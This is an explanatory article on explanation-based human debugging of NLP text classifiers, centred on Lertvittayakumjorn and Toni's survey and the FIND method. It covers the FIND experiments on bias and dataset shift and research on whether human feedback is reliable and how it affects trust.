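# Francesca Toni and Piyawat Lertvittayakumjorn on explanation-based human debugging of NLP models

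## What is explanation-based human debugging?

Explanation-based human debugging (EBHD) is a way of repairing a trained machine-learning model. A person looks at an explanation of how the model reaches its outputs and says what is wrong, and the model's developers use that feedback to change the model. The name comes from *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of such work in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Most of the work concerns text classifiers, which learn from examples labelled by people to assign a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a product review.

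A classifier can classify text accurately for bad reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained one to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, using 20Newsgroups, a widely used collection of messages from online discussion groups. It classified 94% of the held-out posts correctly, but it relied partly on the word "Posting", which comes from the message headers and has nothing to do with religion. The word occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. A pattern that goes with a label by accident like this is called an artifact. The link between "Posting" and atheism is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but is not the reason for the label.

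A test on held-out posts cannot expose the fault, because those posts come from the same collection and carry the same headers. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore gathered 819 web pages for each class from elsewhere. The classifier labelled 57.3% of these correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They also trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words by hand. It did worse than the first on the original test (88.6%) but better on the new pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by the original test score would have picked the version that did worse on new pages.

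A neural network does not contain a bad rule that someone could find and delete. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) explain in *FIND* that a deep text classifier first turns a text into a list of numbers and then computes the class from that list. People cannot interpret the numbers or the weights that produce them. Developers can guard against weaknesses they foresee. To counter gender bias, for example, they can add copies of the training texts with the genders swapped. Developers discover other faults only after training, and someone then has to find out what the finished model is doing.

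Explanations are supposed to supply that knowledge. A local explanation accounts for one prediction. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a talk on the survey, Lertvittayakumjorn (2021) used the example of a review that calls a book "very boring" and that a model labels negative. The explanation might highlight "boring", show the same review with "awesome" instead of "boring", or show a similar review from the training data. A global explanation describes how the model works for any input. For a simple classifier, it could list every word the model counts and its weight.

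LIME, a common method for local explanations, comes from the same paper by Ribeiro and colleagues and needs no access to the model's internals. It deletes words at random from the text, records the classifier's output on each altered copy, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Let f(z) be the classifier's output on a copy z, g(z) the formula's output, and π(z) a measure of how close z is to the original. LIME looks for a g that uses only a few words and keeps the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² over the copies small. Each word's coefficient in g is its relevance score.

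### The work at Imperial College London

Piyawat Lertvittayakumjorn did this research as a doctoral student in computing at Imperial College London, with Francesca Toni as supervisor and co-author. Their first study of the subject, *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019), tested whether explanations tell people anything useful. It compared nine ways of producing local explanations, including two baselines that picked words or phrases at random. Participants had three tasks: to tell a good classifier from a poor one, to guess the predicted class from the highlighted text, and to work out the right class when the classifier was unsure.

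The first task is the most relevant to debugging. On Amazon product reviews, the good network had a macro F1 of 0.90. The poor one, which the researchers trained for a single pass through the data, had a macro F1 of 0.81. F1 combines precision and recall. If a filter flags 10 messages as junk, 8 of them correctly, and 16 junk messages arrived in all, its precision is 8/10 = 0.8, its recall is 8/16 = 0.5, and its F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class.

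Participants saw the same review twice, with each network's evidence highlighted, and chose the network that seemed more reasonable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the best explanation method scored 0.07, which was not significantly better than random highlighting. On a second dataset, of scientific abstracts, two methods helped somewhat, but only when both networks had predicted correctly. In an earlier study by Ribeiro and colleagues, most people picked the better of two religion classifiers. The results probably differ because the flaw in the religion classifier was more obvious, a distinction the survey also draws. A header word stands out at once, whereas insufficient training may not show up in any particular word.

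*FIND* followed in 2020, with Lucia Specia as the second author and Toni as the third. It lets people switch off faulty features inside a classifier instead of marking words in single predictions. Lertvittayakumjorn's doctoral thesis, *Explainable NLP for Human-AI Collaboration*, is dated September 2021. It presents the debugging framework between a study of explanation methods and a new explanation method that draws on computational argumentation. Toni and Specia supervised the thesis. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni published the survey in the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* on 30 December 2021. Lertvittayakumjorn is the first author of all three papers, so the approach is not Toni's alone.

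### Finding a fault and fixing it

Some machine learning researchers use "bug" to mean a mistake in the code, while others use it for a test error that is especially damaging or hard to explain. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni follow Adebayo and colleagues (2020), who define a bug as contamination in the learning or prediction process that makes the model predict wrongly or learn associations that cause errors. By that definition the religion classifier has a bug, even though its code runs as written and nearly all its test answers are right. Wrong labels in the training data also count, as does bad behaviour when the model is tested on data from a different source than its training data (an out-of-distribution test).

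"Debugging" is also ambiguous. Some researchers use it to mean finding the cause of a model's errors, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni insist that it must also fix the fault, or at least mitigate it. EBHD therefore means fixing or mitigating bugs in a trained model using feedback that people give after seeing explanations of the model. Tools that only expose weaknesses don't count as EBHD. This standard is demanding because a persuasive explanation isn't enough without evidence that the changed model behaves better.

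The process has three steps: people see explanations, they give feedback, and the feedback is used to update the model. One pass may be enough, or the cycle may repeat with new explanations from the updated model, so that people can fix the worst faults first. Repeating the cycle is risky because corrections that each improve one prediction can together make the model worse overall, a problem called "local decision pitfalls".

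A developer trains the model and organises the debugging, while a feedback provider inspects the explanations and says what is wrong. One person can fill both roles, but the developers of a classifier for medical records will rarely know enough medicine to judge its explanations, and would have to ask doctors. In an email program that suggests folders, the feedback could come from ordinary users long after release, and the debugging would then have to take their trust and frustration into account.

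The survey's worked example is the religion classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues hired workers who were not experts in machine learning through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw ten posts, with the ten words that LIME scored as most important in each, and marked the words that should not affect the classification. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. Ten workers in the first round led to ten new classifiers. Five more people reviewed each of these, which produced 50, and a third round produced 250.

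A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each path from the first classifier to a final one took just under eleven minutes of human time and removed about 200 words. The workers largely agreed, with at least half of them choosing 174 of the words and all of them choosing 68. Accuracy on the outside web pages, which no worker saw, rose with each round. The classifiers also improved more when an algorithm picked ten posts whose explanations together covered many influential words than when the ten posts were random.

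This case suited human debugging because the fault lay in single words, and common knowledge is enough to see that "Posting" is not evidence of atheism.

### Three ways to change the model

Deleting words improves the training data. Developers can also let people adjust the model's parameters directly. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) did this in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* with EluciDebug, a prototype that looks like an email program and sorts messages into folders. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) call the approach behind EluciDebug the first framework to explicitly use explanations in interactive learning.

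EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which relies on counts of how often each word occurs in each class. It estimates a word's probability in a class as (p + F) divided by the sum of p + F over all words. F is the number of times the word occurs in that class's training messages, and p is a small constant, usually 1, that keeps the probability from being zero. The user sees a bar for each word and can drag it up to raise that word's p, which has the same effect as if the word had occurred more often in that class.

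Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people half an hour to improve a classifier that separated hockey messages from baseball messages and started with only ten labelled examples. The 40 people who had the explanations and the bars reached an average F1 of 0.85. The 37 who could only label messages reached 0.77, although they labelled an average of 182 messages each, compared with 47 in the first group. That advantage depended on the classifier's short word list. When the researchers recomputed the results with every word in the labelled messages as a feature, the label-only group scored 0.94 and the other group 0.87. Where labels are easy to get, plain labelling may therefore be the better use of someone's time.

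Adjusting parameters is fast because the model needs no retraining, but it works only when the user understands what the parameters mean, which rules out most neural networks. A user who moves a bar to fix the prediction for one message may also make the predictions for other messages worse, so EluciDebug shows which predictions have changed and has an undo button.

Better training data can help any kind of model. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, designed CAIPI to address predictions that are "right for the wrong reasons". CAIPI picks an example, predicts its class and shows a LIME explanation. If the class is right but the explanation contains irrelevant words, the user marks them. For each marked word, CAIPI makes several copies of the example with that word changed and the label kept, adds them to the training data and retrains the model. The model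 learns from these copies that the label does not depend on that word.

In a test with images, Teso and Kersting planted a small patch in every picture. The patch's shade depended on the label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network trained on these got only 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one altered copy of each training picture, with the patch randomised, raised that to 82%. In a test with atheism and Christianity posts, corrections steadily improved the explanations. A program that made no mistakes stood in for the user in both tests, so the results show what perfect feedback can do. The main drawback of this route is retraining, which takes considerable computation for a large network. The new data also may not change the model, since the altered copies had little effect on one type of classifier in the experiments.

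Feedback can also shape the training process. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, three of whom later helped build EluciDebug, tried this early on in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (2009). They had algorithms sort 122 emails from the archive of the energy company Enron into four folders, then printed the emails with explanations. Thirteen students without a computer science background could write on the printouts, move them around and comment freely.

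The researchers then tried to build some of this advice into the learning algorithms. One technique translated it into constraints on training. The other, user co-training, treated the feedback as a second classifier that worked alongside the main one. *FIND* belongs to this family because it retrains a network after disabling the features that people reject. Such methods also require retraining, and some work with only one kind of model. For example, a developer can correct attention weights, which set how much each part of the input counts, only in a model that has them. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues add that it is unclear how to apply the early techniques for simple classifiers to deep ones. When the survey came out, no study had tested which technique suits which task or model.

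### What the survey covers

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni looked for studies by following citations to and from a few pivotal papers, including those on EluciDebug, LIME and CAIPI. They also ran 16 keyword searches on the academic search engine Semantic Scholar and kept the 234 papers that appeared in the top 100 results of at least two searches. After checking these by hand, they selected 15 studies. They excluded work that debugs without explanations, falls outside language processing, or reveals bugs without fixing them.

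The 15 studies cover a narrow sample of language processing. All use English, and 13 involve text classification, probably because lay people can easily understand the explanations and respond to them. Five use 20Newsgroups, a dataset that is easy to debug because it has many artifacts. Nine work with naive Bayes or logistic regression, which are simple enough to interpret directly. Eleven change the training data, alone or along with something else. Four use only simulated feedback instead of feedback from people.

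Only two of the studies use pretrained language models such as BERT, which learn from large amounts of general text before being trained for a particular task. Yao and colleagues (2021) worked on tasks such as hate speech detection. Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *HILDIF*, worked on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and used influential training examples as explanations. Pretrained models already dominated the field by then, so most of the evidence for EBHD came from kinds of models that researchers were moving away from.

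## How does FIND let people correct a text classifier, and how well did it work?

In FIND (Feature Investigation and Disabling), people judge a classifier's features, the numbers it computes from a text before choosing a class. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues argued that correcting individual predictions instead fixes only the faults that appear in the examples people see, and can lead to local decision pitfalls, where separate improvements combine to make the model worse.

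Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, tested something close to the second worry with 25 people who had studied or built machine-learning models. Each participant decided, for 56 words in turn, whether a classifier should use the word to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones. The screen showed the classifier's F1 on 100 development reviews with and without the word, and the system retrained the classifier whenever a participant removed one. Average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development reviews but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 test reviews not used in the decisions.

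The fall was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the participants' work had no effect than that it did harm. They were also choosing words rather than correcting predictions. One of the simulations by Wu and colleagues is closer to FIND's concern. A program took the worst misclassified texts in turn and changed the word features until the classifier labelled each one correctly. This had no significant effect on test scores. Across all the simulations, changing features by hand tended to help when the classifier had 500 examples and to hurt when it had 5,000. Local fixes therefore often seem to waste time, and they may harm a model that already has enough data.

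Wu and colleagues suggested showing people an overall picture of the model before asking them for changes. FIND partly does this, because it uses the whole training set to depict each feature. But its workers still judge each feature without seeing the others, so it probably doesn't solve the problem entirely.

### From a feature to a word cloud

The first part of the classifier, the feature extractor, computes the features f = (f₁, …, f_d). The final layer turns them into a probability for each class:

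p = softmax(Wf + b)

W is a table of weights with one row per class and one column per feature, and b holds one constant per class. Softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If someone knows what a feature responds to, its column in W shows which class the feature favours, but finding out what it responds to is difficult.

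The main experiments used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which make this fairly easy. A CNN has a set of filters, each of which scores every run of words of a fixed length in the text, here two, three or four words. The highest score from each filter becomes the value of one feature. Each network had ten filters for each length, and so 30 features.

To trace a feature back to words, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an existing method for explaining predictions. LRP normally starts from the network's output, but FIND starts it from a feature. The feature's value passes backwards through the network, and each neuron divides what it receives among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed. If neuron k has relevance R_k, neuron j in the layer before receives

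R_{j←k} = z_jk / (ε + Σ_j′ z_j′k) × R_k

where z_jk = x_j w_jk + b_k/n is the contribution of j to k. In that expression x_j is the value of neuron j, w_jk is the weight of its connection to k, and b_k/n is an equal share of k's constant among its n inputs. The tiny number ε (10⁻⁷ in the experiments) keeps the division stable. Suppose a neuron has relevance 0.8 and two inputs that contribute 3 and 1. The inputs then receive about 0.6 and 0.2. A word's final score is the sum of the relevance that reaches the numbers representing it.

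For each filter in a CNN, only the run of words in a text that activates that filter most strongly gets a nonzero score. FIND collects these phrases from all the training texts and draws them as a word cloud, with larger type for phrases that activate the filter more strongly. One cloud contains "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

### Switching a feature off

Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at each cloud and chose the class it seemed relevant to, or answered that it could be either. FIND compares the majority answer with the weights. If the "love" cloud belongs to a feature that pushes reviews towards "negative", the network has learned something wrong. A feature with the same cloud would also be a problem in a network that sorts products into categories, since people love products in every category. FIND disables the feature in both cases.

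It does so with a mask Q, a table of the same shape as W that starts out full of ones:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

The operation ⊙ multiplies each weight by the number in the same position in Q. Setting the i-th column of Q to zero removes feature i's influence on every class.

In an invented example, a classifier labels biographies "surgeon" or "nurse" using two features, one for surgical phrases and one for phrases with "she" or "her". A female surgeon's biography gives f = (1, 2). The weights are (1.0, −0.5) for surgeon and (−1.0, 0.8) for nurse, and the bias b is zero. The surgeon score is 1.0 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, and the nurse score is −1.0 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 0.6, so softmax gives "nurse" a probability of 65%. After the mask removes the second feature, the scores are 1 for surgeon and −1 for nurse, and the probability of "surgeon" is 88%.

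These figures are from before retraining. In the last step, FIND freezes the feature extractor and the mask and retrains the final layer on the original data, so that the network makes full use of the remaining features. This takes little compute because, for two classes, the final layer has 62 adjustable numbers, against 27,030 in the filters. Retraining can't restore a disabled feature or create a better one, and it uses the same flawed data as before.

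### Can people judge a feature from its cloud?

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues first tested whether people's opinions of the word clouds were informative. They trained CNNs on only 500 Yelp restaurant reviews, so that some features would be useful and others would fit quirks of the sample. Workers rated each cloud on a five-point scale from mostly positive to mostly negative. Each answer gave the feature a score between −2 and 2, positive if it agreed with the feature's weights and negative if it contradicted them. The researchers then sorted the 30 features by score into three groups of ten and disabled different groups. As in all the experiments, they did this for three separately trained networks and averaged the results.

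The ratings picked out the features that the network needed. Disabling the ten best-rated features lowered macro F1 on 38,000 test reviews from 0.732 to 0.676, and disabling the best twenty lowered it to 0.599. Without the middle ten, it fell only to 0.710. Disabling the ten worst raised the score to 0.743, but the standard deviation between runs was about 0.04, so this gain could easily be chance. In a second test, with four categories of Amazon products and only 100 training examples, disabling the ten worst lowered the score from 0.829 to 0.821, so even badly rated features held some useful information there.

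People could tell important features from unimportant ones, which is a different skill from finding harmful ones. A harmful feature might look like one badly rated feature from Yelp. It scored −0.7 on average because some workers thought its word cloud was positive, while the network gave it a weight of 0.385 for "negative" and 0.209 for "positive".

### Gender bias

The surgeon example above simplifies a real test that used Biosbias, a dataset of short biographies from the web. The task was to label each person a surgeon or a nurse. Because most surgeons in the data are men and most nurses are women, classifiers often mislabel female surgeons and male nurses. The researchers firmly told the workers not to treat gendered words as evidence for either job.

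They measured bias with the false positive equality difference (FPED):

FPED = |FPR − FPR_female| + |FPR − FPR_male|

FPR is the false positive rate, here the share of surgeons whom the classifier labels as nurses. The other two terms are the same rate for biographies that contain female words, such as "she" or "wife", and for those that contain male words, such as "he" or "husband". If a classifier mislabels 10% of all surgeons, 25% of the women and 5% of the men, its FPED is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. The false negative equality difference (FNED) is the same sum for the opposite error, nurses labelled as surgeons. Zero means the error rates are equal.

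The second task was to detect abusive language in the Waseem dataset, named after one of its creators. Classifiers trained on it tend to label harmless texts about women as abusive. "Abusive" is the positive class, so FPED measures how much the rate of these false alarms differs between groups.

| | Original | Crowd's choices | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: features disabled (of 30) | 0 | 11.33 | 12 |
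| Biographies: FPED | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Biographies: FNED | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| Biographies: macro F1 | 0.950 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| Abusive language: features disabled (of 30) | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Abusive language: FPED | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| Abusive language: FNED | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |
| Abusive language: macro F1 | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.743 |

On the biographies, the crowd's choices cut the false-positive gap by about a third and the false-negative gap by more than half, while lowering macro F1 by under two points. The workers had kept features whose word clouds mixed gender with occupation, such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students", which was reasonable because those phrases do indicate a job. The researchers suspected that these features were still biased, so they asked one annotator to disable every feature whose prominent phrases contained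 a gendered word. Both gaps then fell significantly further. The annotator disabled nearly the same number of features as the crowd, so the further improvement came from the choice of features.

For abusive language detection, the crowd's choices made the bias worse, raising FPED from 0.232 to 0.303. They also increased gender bias when the researchers tested the same networks on Wikitoxic, a separate collection of Wikipedia comments. The workers had again kept mixed features, including one that responded to "these girls are terrible". Retraining may have put more weight on such features once others were gone, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

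The stricter rule, which they called "brutal", lowered FPED on Waseem only slightly, from 0.232 to 0.205. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.03, and neither FPED nor FNED fell significantly. The rule also lowered macro F1 by four points, mostly because F1 for abusive texts, which the classifier is meant to detect, dropped from 0.682 to 0.614. On Wikitoxic the rule reduced FNED but left FPED close to its original value, and macro F1 fell by about one point.

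The biographies are thus the only clear success against gender bias, and even there it's hard to say how much human judgement contributed. The researchers did not compare the crowd's choices with an automatic selection, or with disabling eleven or twelve features at random. A program with a list of gendered words might have applied the stricter rule just as well. The rule also came from people who already knew which bias they were looking for, which weakens Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues' claim that FIND can remove biases nobody had thought of beforehand.

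### Moving to new data

The other repair experiment dealt with dataset shift, where a classifier is used on texts that differ from those it was trained on. The researchers trained CNNs to separate the atheism and Christianity posts in 20Newsgroups and tested them on web pages that Ribeiro and colleagues had collected. They had removed the headers and footers from the posts, so the word "Posting" was no longer the main problem. Many of the prominent words for atheism were instead people's names, such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider.

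The crowd's answers led FIND to disable 14.33 of the 30 features on average. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on 20Newsgroups but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the outside pages. The gain was largest for atheism, where F1 rose about 15 points from 0.567. One would expect this pattern if the disabled features were artifacts of 20Newsgroups. Ordinary crowd workers achieved this result, the best in the paper, with no stricter rule.

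Again, the experiment did not include a comparison with features chosen at random or automatically. The problem here came from names, so a simpler remedy might also have worked. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey cites a criticism by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2020) that experiments in this field often use obvious artifacts, which developers could remove by deleting punctuation and blanking out names before training.

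FIND made little difference on product reviews. The researchers trained networks on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery and tested them on reviews of other products. The crowd's answers led them to disable only six features. One responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in positive clothing reviews ("my 3 year old son loves this") but are little help in predicting whether someone liked an album. Macro F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews and from 0.793 to 0.797 on a mixture of products. These gains were statistically significant but under one point, and the score on clothing fell from 0.862 to 0.856. There was little to repair because most of the features were already relevant.

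Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni later concluded that FIND works better on significant bugs than on less obvious ones, such as those in these product reviews. They suggest that an overview of a complex model can hardly include enough detail to reveal a subtle fault. But their example of a significant bug is gender bias in abusive-language detection, where the crowd's choices had widened the gap. The newsgroup names or the surgeons and nurses would have supported the point better.

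### Where the method runs into difficulty

FIND needs an accurate picture of each feature, and the researchers managed this only for CNNs. They also tried the rating experiment on bidirectional LSTMs (BiLSTMs), networks that read a text word by word in both directions. A BiLSTM feature can take negative values and isn't tied to one short phrase, so they drew two word clouds for each feature, one for words that pushed it up and one for words that pushed it down. On the Yelp reviews, disabling the ten best-rated features hardly changed macro F1 (0.799 to 0.798), while disabling the middle ten lowered it to 0.785, so the ratings had failed to identify the features that mattered. The ratings worked somewhat better on the Amazon products, but Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues concluded that their word clouds might not describe BiLSTM features accurately.

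In the Yelp test, the BiLSTM still scored at least 0.763 with twenty of its thirty features disabled, which suggests that it stores much the same information in several features. Disabling any one feature might therefore not remove a bias stored this way.

The code that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues released supports only CNNs, and Lertvittayakumjorn's thesis describes FIND as a way to debug "simple deep text classifiers". One obstacle to using it on larger models is the number of features people would have to review. With ten workers per feature, a network with 30 features requires 300 answers, while BERT-base, which has 768 features before its final layer, would require 7,680. The researchers suggest that people could instead disable attention heads, the larger components that control how such a model combines information from different words.

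Privacy is a concern too, because a word cloud consists of phrases from the training data. If the data are medical records or private messages, the workers may see things they shouldn't.

The mixed features in the gender experiments point to a limitation that better instructions can't remove. FIND can only keep or disable a whole feature, but one feature can respond to several patterns, some useful and some harmful. A person judging a feature that responds both to insults and to mentions of women must either keep the bias or lose some ability to detect abuse. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues expected FIND to work better on networks trained to keep different kinds of information in separate features. Researchers have since tried to use sparse autoencoders to separate mixed features in models that are already trained.

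## How reliable is human feedback, and who should give it?

In the FIND experiments, the crowd workers' answers made one classifier less biased but made an abusive language classifier more biased. The method depends on the judgement of the people who review the explanations, so Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni included research on such people in their survey. Some of that research comes from outside NLP, and they assume that its findings also apply to NLP.

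### What people notice and what they miss

Cakmak and colleagues (2010) and Guillory and Bilmes (2011), both cited in the survey, found that people don't want to be constantly asked for the right class for each example. Once people have seen an explanation, they want to correct the model's reasoning too. When Stumpf and colleagues (2009) and Ghai and colleagues (2021) let participants comment freely, they mostly suggested adding or removing words, changing how much a word counts, or combining words. In Stumpf and colleagues' study, these suggestions drew mainly on common sense and knowledge of English, which a label alone cannot convey.

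Ghai and colleagues observed that people giving feedback on explanations concentrated on the few features that differed most from their expectations and ignored the others. Lay people in particular were bad at adjusting numerical weights. Someone may know that "boring" matters in a book review without knowing whether its weight should be 0.3 or 0.5. For this reason, FIND's multiple-choice question probably suits people better than EluciDebug's adjustable bars.

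Showing people more of the model does not necessarily help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) found that people became worse at detecting a model's flaws when they could see all its internal workings, probably because there was too much to take in. They recommended showing such details only on request. The form of an explanation also matters. Participants in Stumpf and colleagues' study understood rules and keywords more easily than similar training examples, and some could not see why the absence of a word would make a classifier more confident.

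Four of the survey's 15 studies avoided these difficulties by simulating the human feedback. Koh and Liang (2017), for instance, flipped 10% of the training labels at random and supplied the true label when their method flagged a suspicious example. Such a test cannot show whether a person would recognise the wrong label, or how tiredness, interruptions and frustration would affect their answers.

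### Does giving feedback build trust or erode it?

Trust matters most when the feedback comes from end users, who may stop using a system they distrust. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni say the evidence on how feedback affects trust is inconclusive, because two studies from 2020 had conflicting results.

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), asked 180 crowd workers to evaluate a classifier that would sort their boss's emails into hockey and baseball. It was trained on only 16 emails and labelled 76.5% of the test emails correctly. Half the workers saw the three words that most influenced each prediction. In each half, a third could not give the model feedback, a third could correct its labels, and a third could name three words it should use.

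Workers who saw explanations trusted the model less, while those who could give either kind of feedback trusted it more. Of the workers who saw explanations but could not give feedback, 73% agreed that using the model would frustrate them. The figure was 48% for those who saw explanations and could name words, and 23% for those who could name words but saw no explanations.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe this as trust recovering once people can respond. But each worker rated the model only once, so the experiment compared different groups and did not track any one person's trust over time. The effect of feedback was also not significantly larger for workers who had seen explanations. In a second experiment, also with 180 workers, the classifier was 94.4% accurate and the general benefit of feedback disappeared. The only significant difference in trust between two groups was that workers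 who had to name words as feedback without seeing an explanation trusted the model less than workers who had neither explanations nor feedback.

Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the feedback only after the experiments. The words workers suggested raised the weak classifier's accuracy to 86.2% on average, and their labels raised it to 83.6%. The strong classifier gained 1.4 points at most. In both experiments, feedback from people who had seen explanations was no more useful than feedback from people who had not, with differences below 0.2 points. This casts some doubt on EBHD, which relies on explanations to elicit useful corrections. The task may explain the result, since people can easily think of good words for hockey and baseball without seeing how a model works.

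In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that giving feedback lowered users' trust in the system. Their 153 participants reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs in which an AI system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Some had to correct every mistake by deleting or drawing boxes, and believed that the system learned from these corrections between rounds. The others only marked each result as right or wrong. The researchers had prepared all the results in advance, so that accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%.

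In a study by Honeycutt and colleagues, people who corrected boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved. The researchers had expected improvement to raise participants' trust. They suspect that making corrections made the errors more memorable, because only wrong results required work.

The two studies conflict less than these summaries suggest. The people who corrected boxes saw no explanations, and in the second email experiment, detailed feedback without explanations also lowered trust. In the first email experiment, workers who named words trusted the classifier more than workers who gave no feedback did, but rated it as less accurate.

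The timing of the questions may account for some of the remaining difference. Smith-Renner and colleagues told workers that their feedback would take effect after the twentieth email, then asked whether they would trust the model with their boss's email, so some workers may have been thinking of the improved model. Honeycutt and colleagues asked their questions after two supposed updates, when people had already seen the apparent effect of their feedback. The tasks also differed, since the email workers named words for every email, whether the prediction was right or wrong. Neither study tested whether the timing or the task explains the difference.

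Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, offer another explanation: redrawing a box corrects a plain mistake, whereas choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion and may feel more like teaching the system to think as you do. They first extended the face experiment to separate the effect of making corrections from the effect of believing that the system was learning. With 107 participants, including some from 2020, that belief made no significant difference. People who redrew boxes were more inclined to think that the system had got worse, but their trust was not significantly lower. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports a drop in trust.

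Two further experiments, with 144 crowd workers and 94 students, used a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Participants who revised its list of five important words did not trust it significantly more or less than those who gave no feedback. These experiments are closer to EBHD than the face experiments, and they suggest a different danger, because every group thought the classifier became more accurate over three rounds although its accuracy stayed at 80%. It is uncertain whether subjectivity explains the contrast with the face experiments, since only the text classifier came with explanations.

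### Does the order of examples matter?

People may also judge a model differently depending on when they see its mistakes. Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw errors early underestimated a system, while people who saw successes early relied on it too much. In interactive debugging, an algorithm often chooses the order of the examples, so a similar effect could distort the feedback.

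In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (2026), Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw 40 heavily blurred photographs, each with a box showing where a fictitious classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm or move each box. In the first experiment the classifier was right 60% of the time overall, but its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed level for a third.

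The researchers scored each answer by how much of the true face area the participant's box covered. The averages were 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75 respectively. Order had a small effect on hard pictures with misplaced boxes, where people who had seen most of the mistakes early were less likely to follow the classifier. Their boxes overlapped with the classifier's by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.24 in each of the other groups.

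The second experiment had two sessions with a supposed update between them. Accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group, and everyone saw the same second session. All three groups scored 0.78 in that session, and their earlier experience had no significant effect on how much they agreed with the classifier. Ratings of trust and accuracy did not differ between the groups in either experiment.

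Order therefore looks like a minor problem, at least for this task. A more serious problem is that people were less accurate when the model needed correcting. In the first experiment, feedback scored 0.80 when the classifier's box was right and 0.69 when it was wrong. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since confirming a good box is easier than finding a blurred face. Finding a face also requires no judgement about what a model should rely on, so Pesenti and colleagues' scores may not carry over to questions that do, such as whether "his surgical expertise" is fair evidence that someone is a surgeon.

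### Who should give feedback, and what should they know?

Because one person's feedback may be incomplete or wrong, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend pooling several people's answers. They also recommend letting people check and change their feedback before it affects the model. If nine people each judge a word correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if a common misconception means each person is right only 40% of the time, pooling makes the result worse, and the majority is right about 27% of the time. FIND already used ten answers per feature, which did not prevent the harmful choices on abusive language.

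After an update, developers should show people what changed, in small steps and in real time if possible. This follows the principles of correctability that Kulesza and colleagues proposed in 2015, under which people should be able to act on an explanation and undo their changes, and the system should take their feedback into account and show its effects gradually. Showing people what changed would also correct false expectations. In the first email experiment, 47% of the workers who had given no feedback still expected the model to improve. The textbook experiments suggest that developers should include test results too, since people's impressions of improvement can be wrong.

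Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni consider developers or in-house experts safer feedback providers than end users. Faulty models tend to produce implausible explanations, which can damage users' trust, and it is unclear whether giving feedback helps or hurts that trust. This argument is about protecting trust and does not show that experts give better feedback. Experts can be misled too. Kaur and colleagues (2020), whom they cite, found that some users of explanation tools trusted them too much because the tools were popular and had attractive charts.

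Some bugs, however, can't be fixed without feedback from end users. For these, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest inferring feedback from how users behave after seeing explanations. Alternatively, developers could ask users about the explanations in a separate questionnaire, without saying they come from the live system.

The second suggestion would let users report a fault without losing confidence in a product that mostly works. Too little trust can be dangerous. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a case in which train operators switched off alarms they distrusted and accidents increased. But the suggestion protects trust by withholding evidence that ought to affect it. Users have good reason to trust a live system less if it relies on something absurd, and they cannot guard against the fault if they don't know their system has it. Developers also could not show users what their feedback had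 changed without revealing where the explanations came from.

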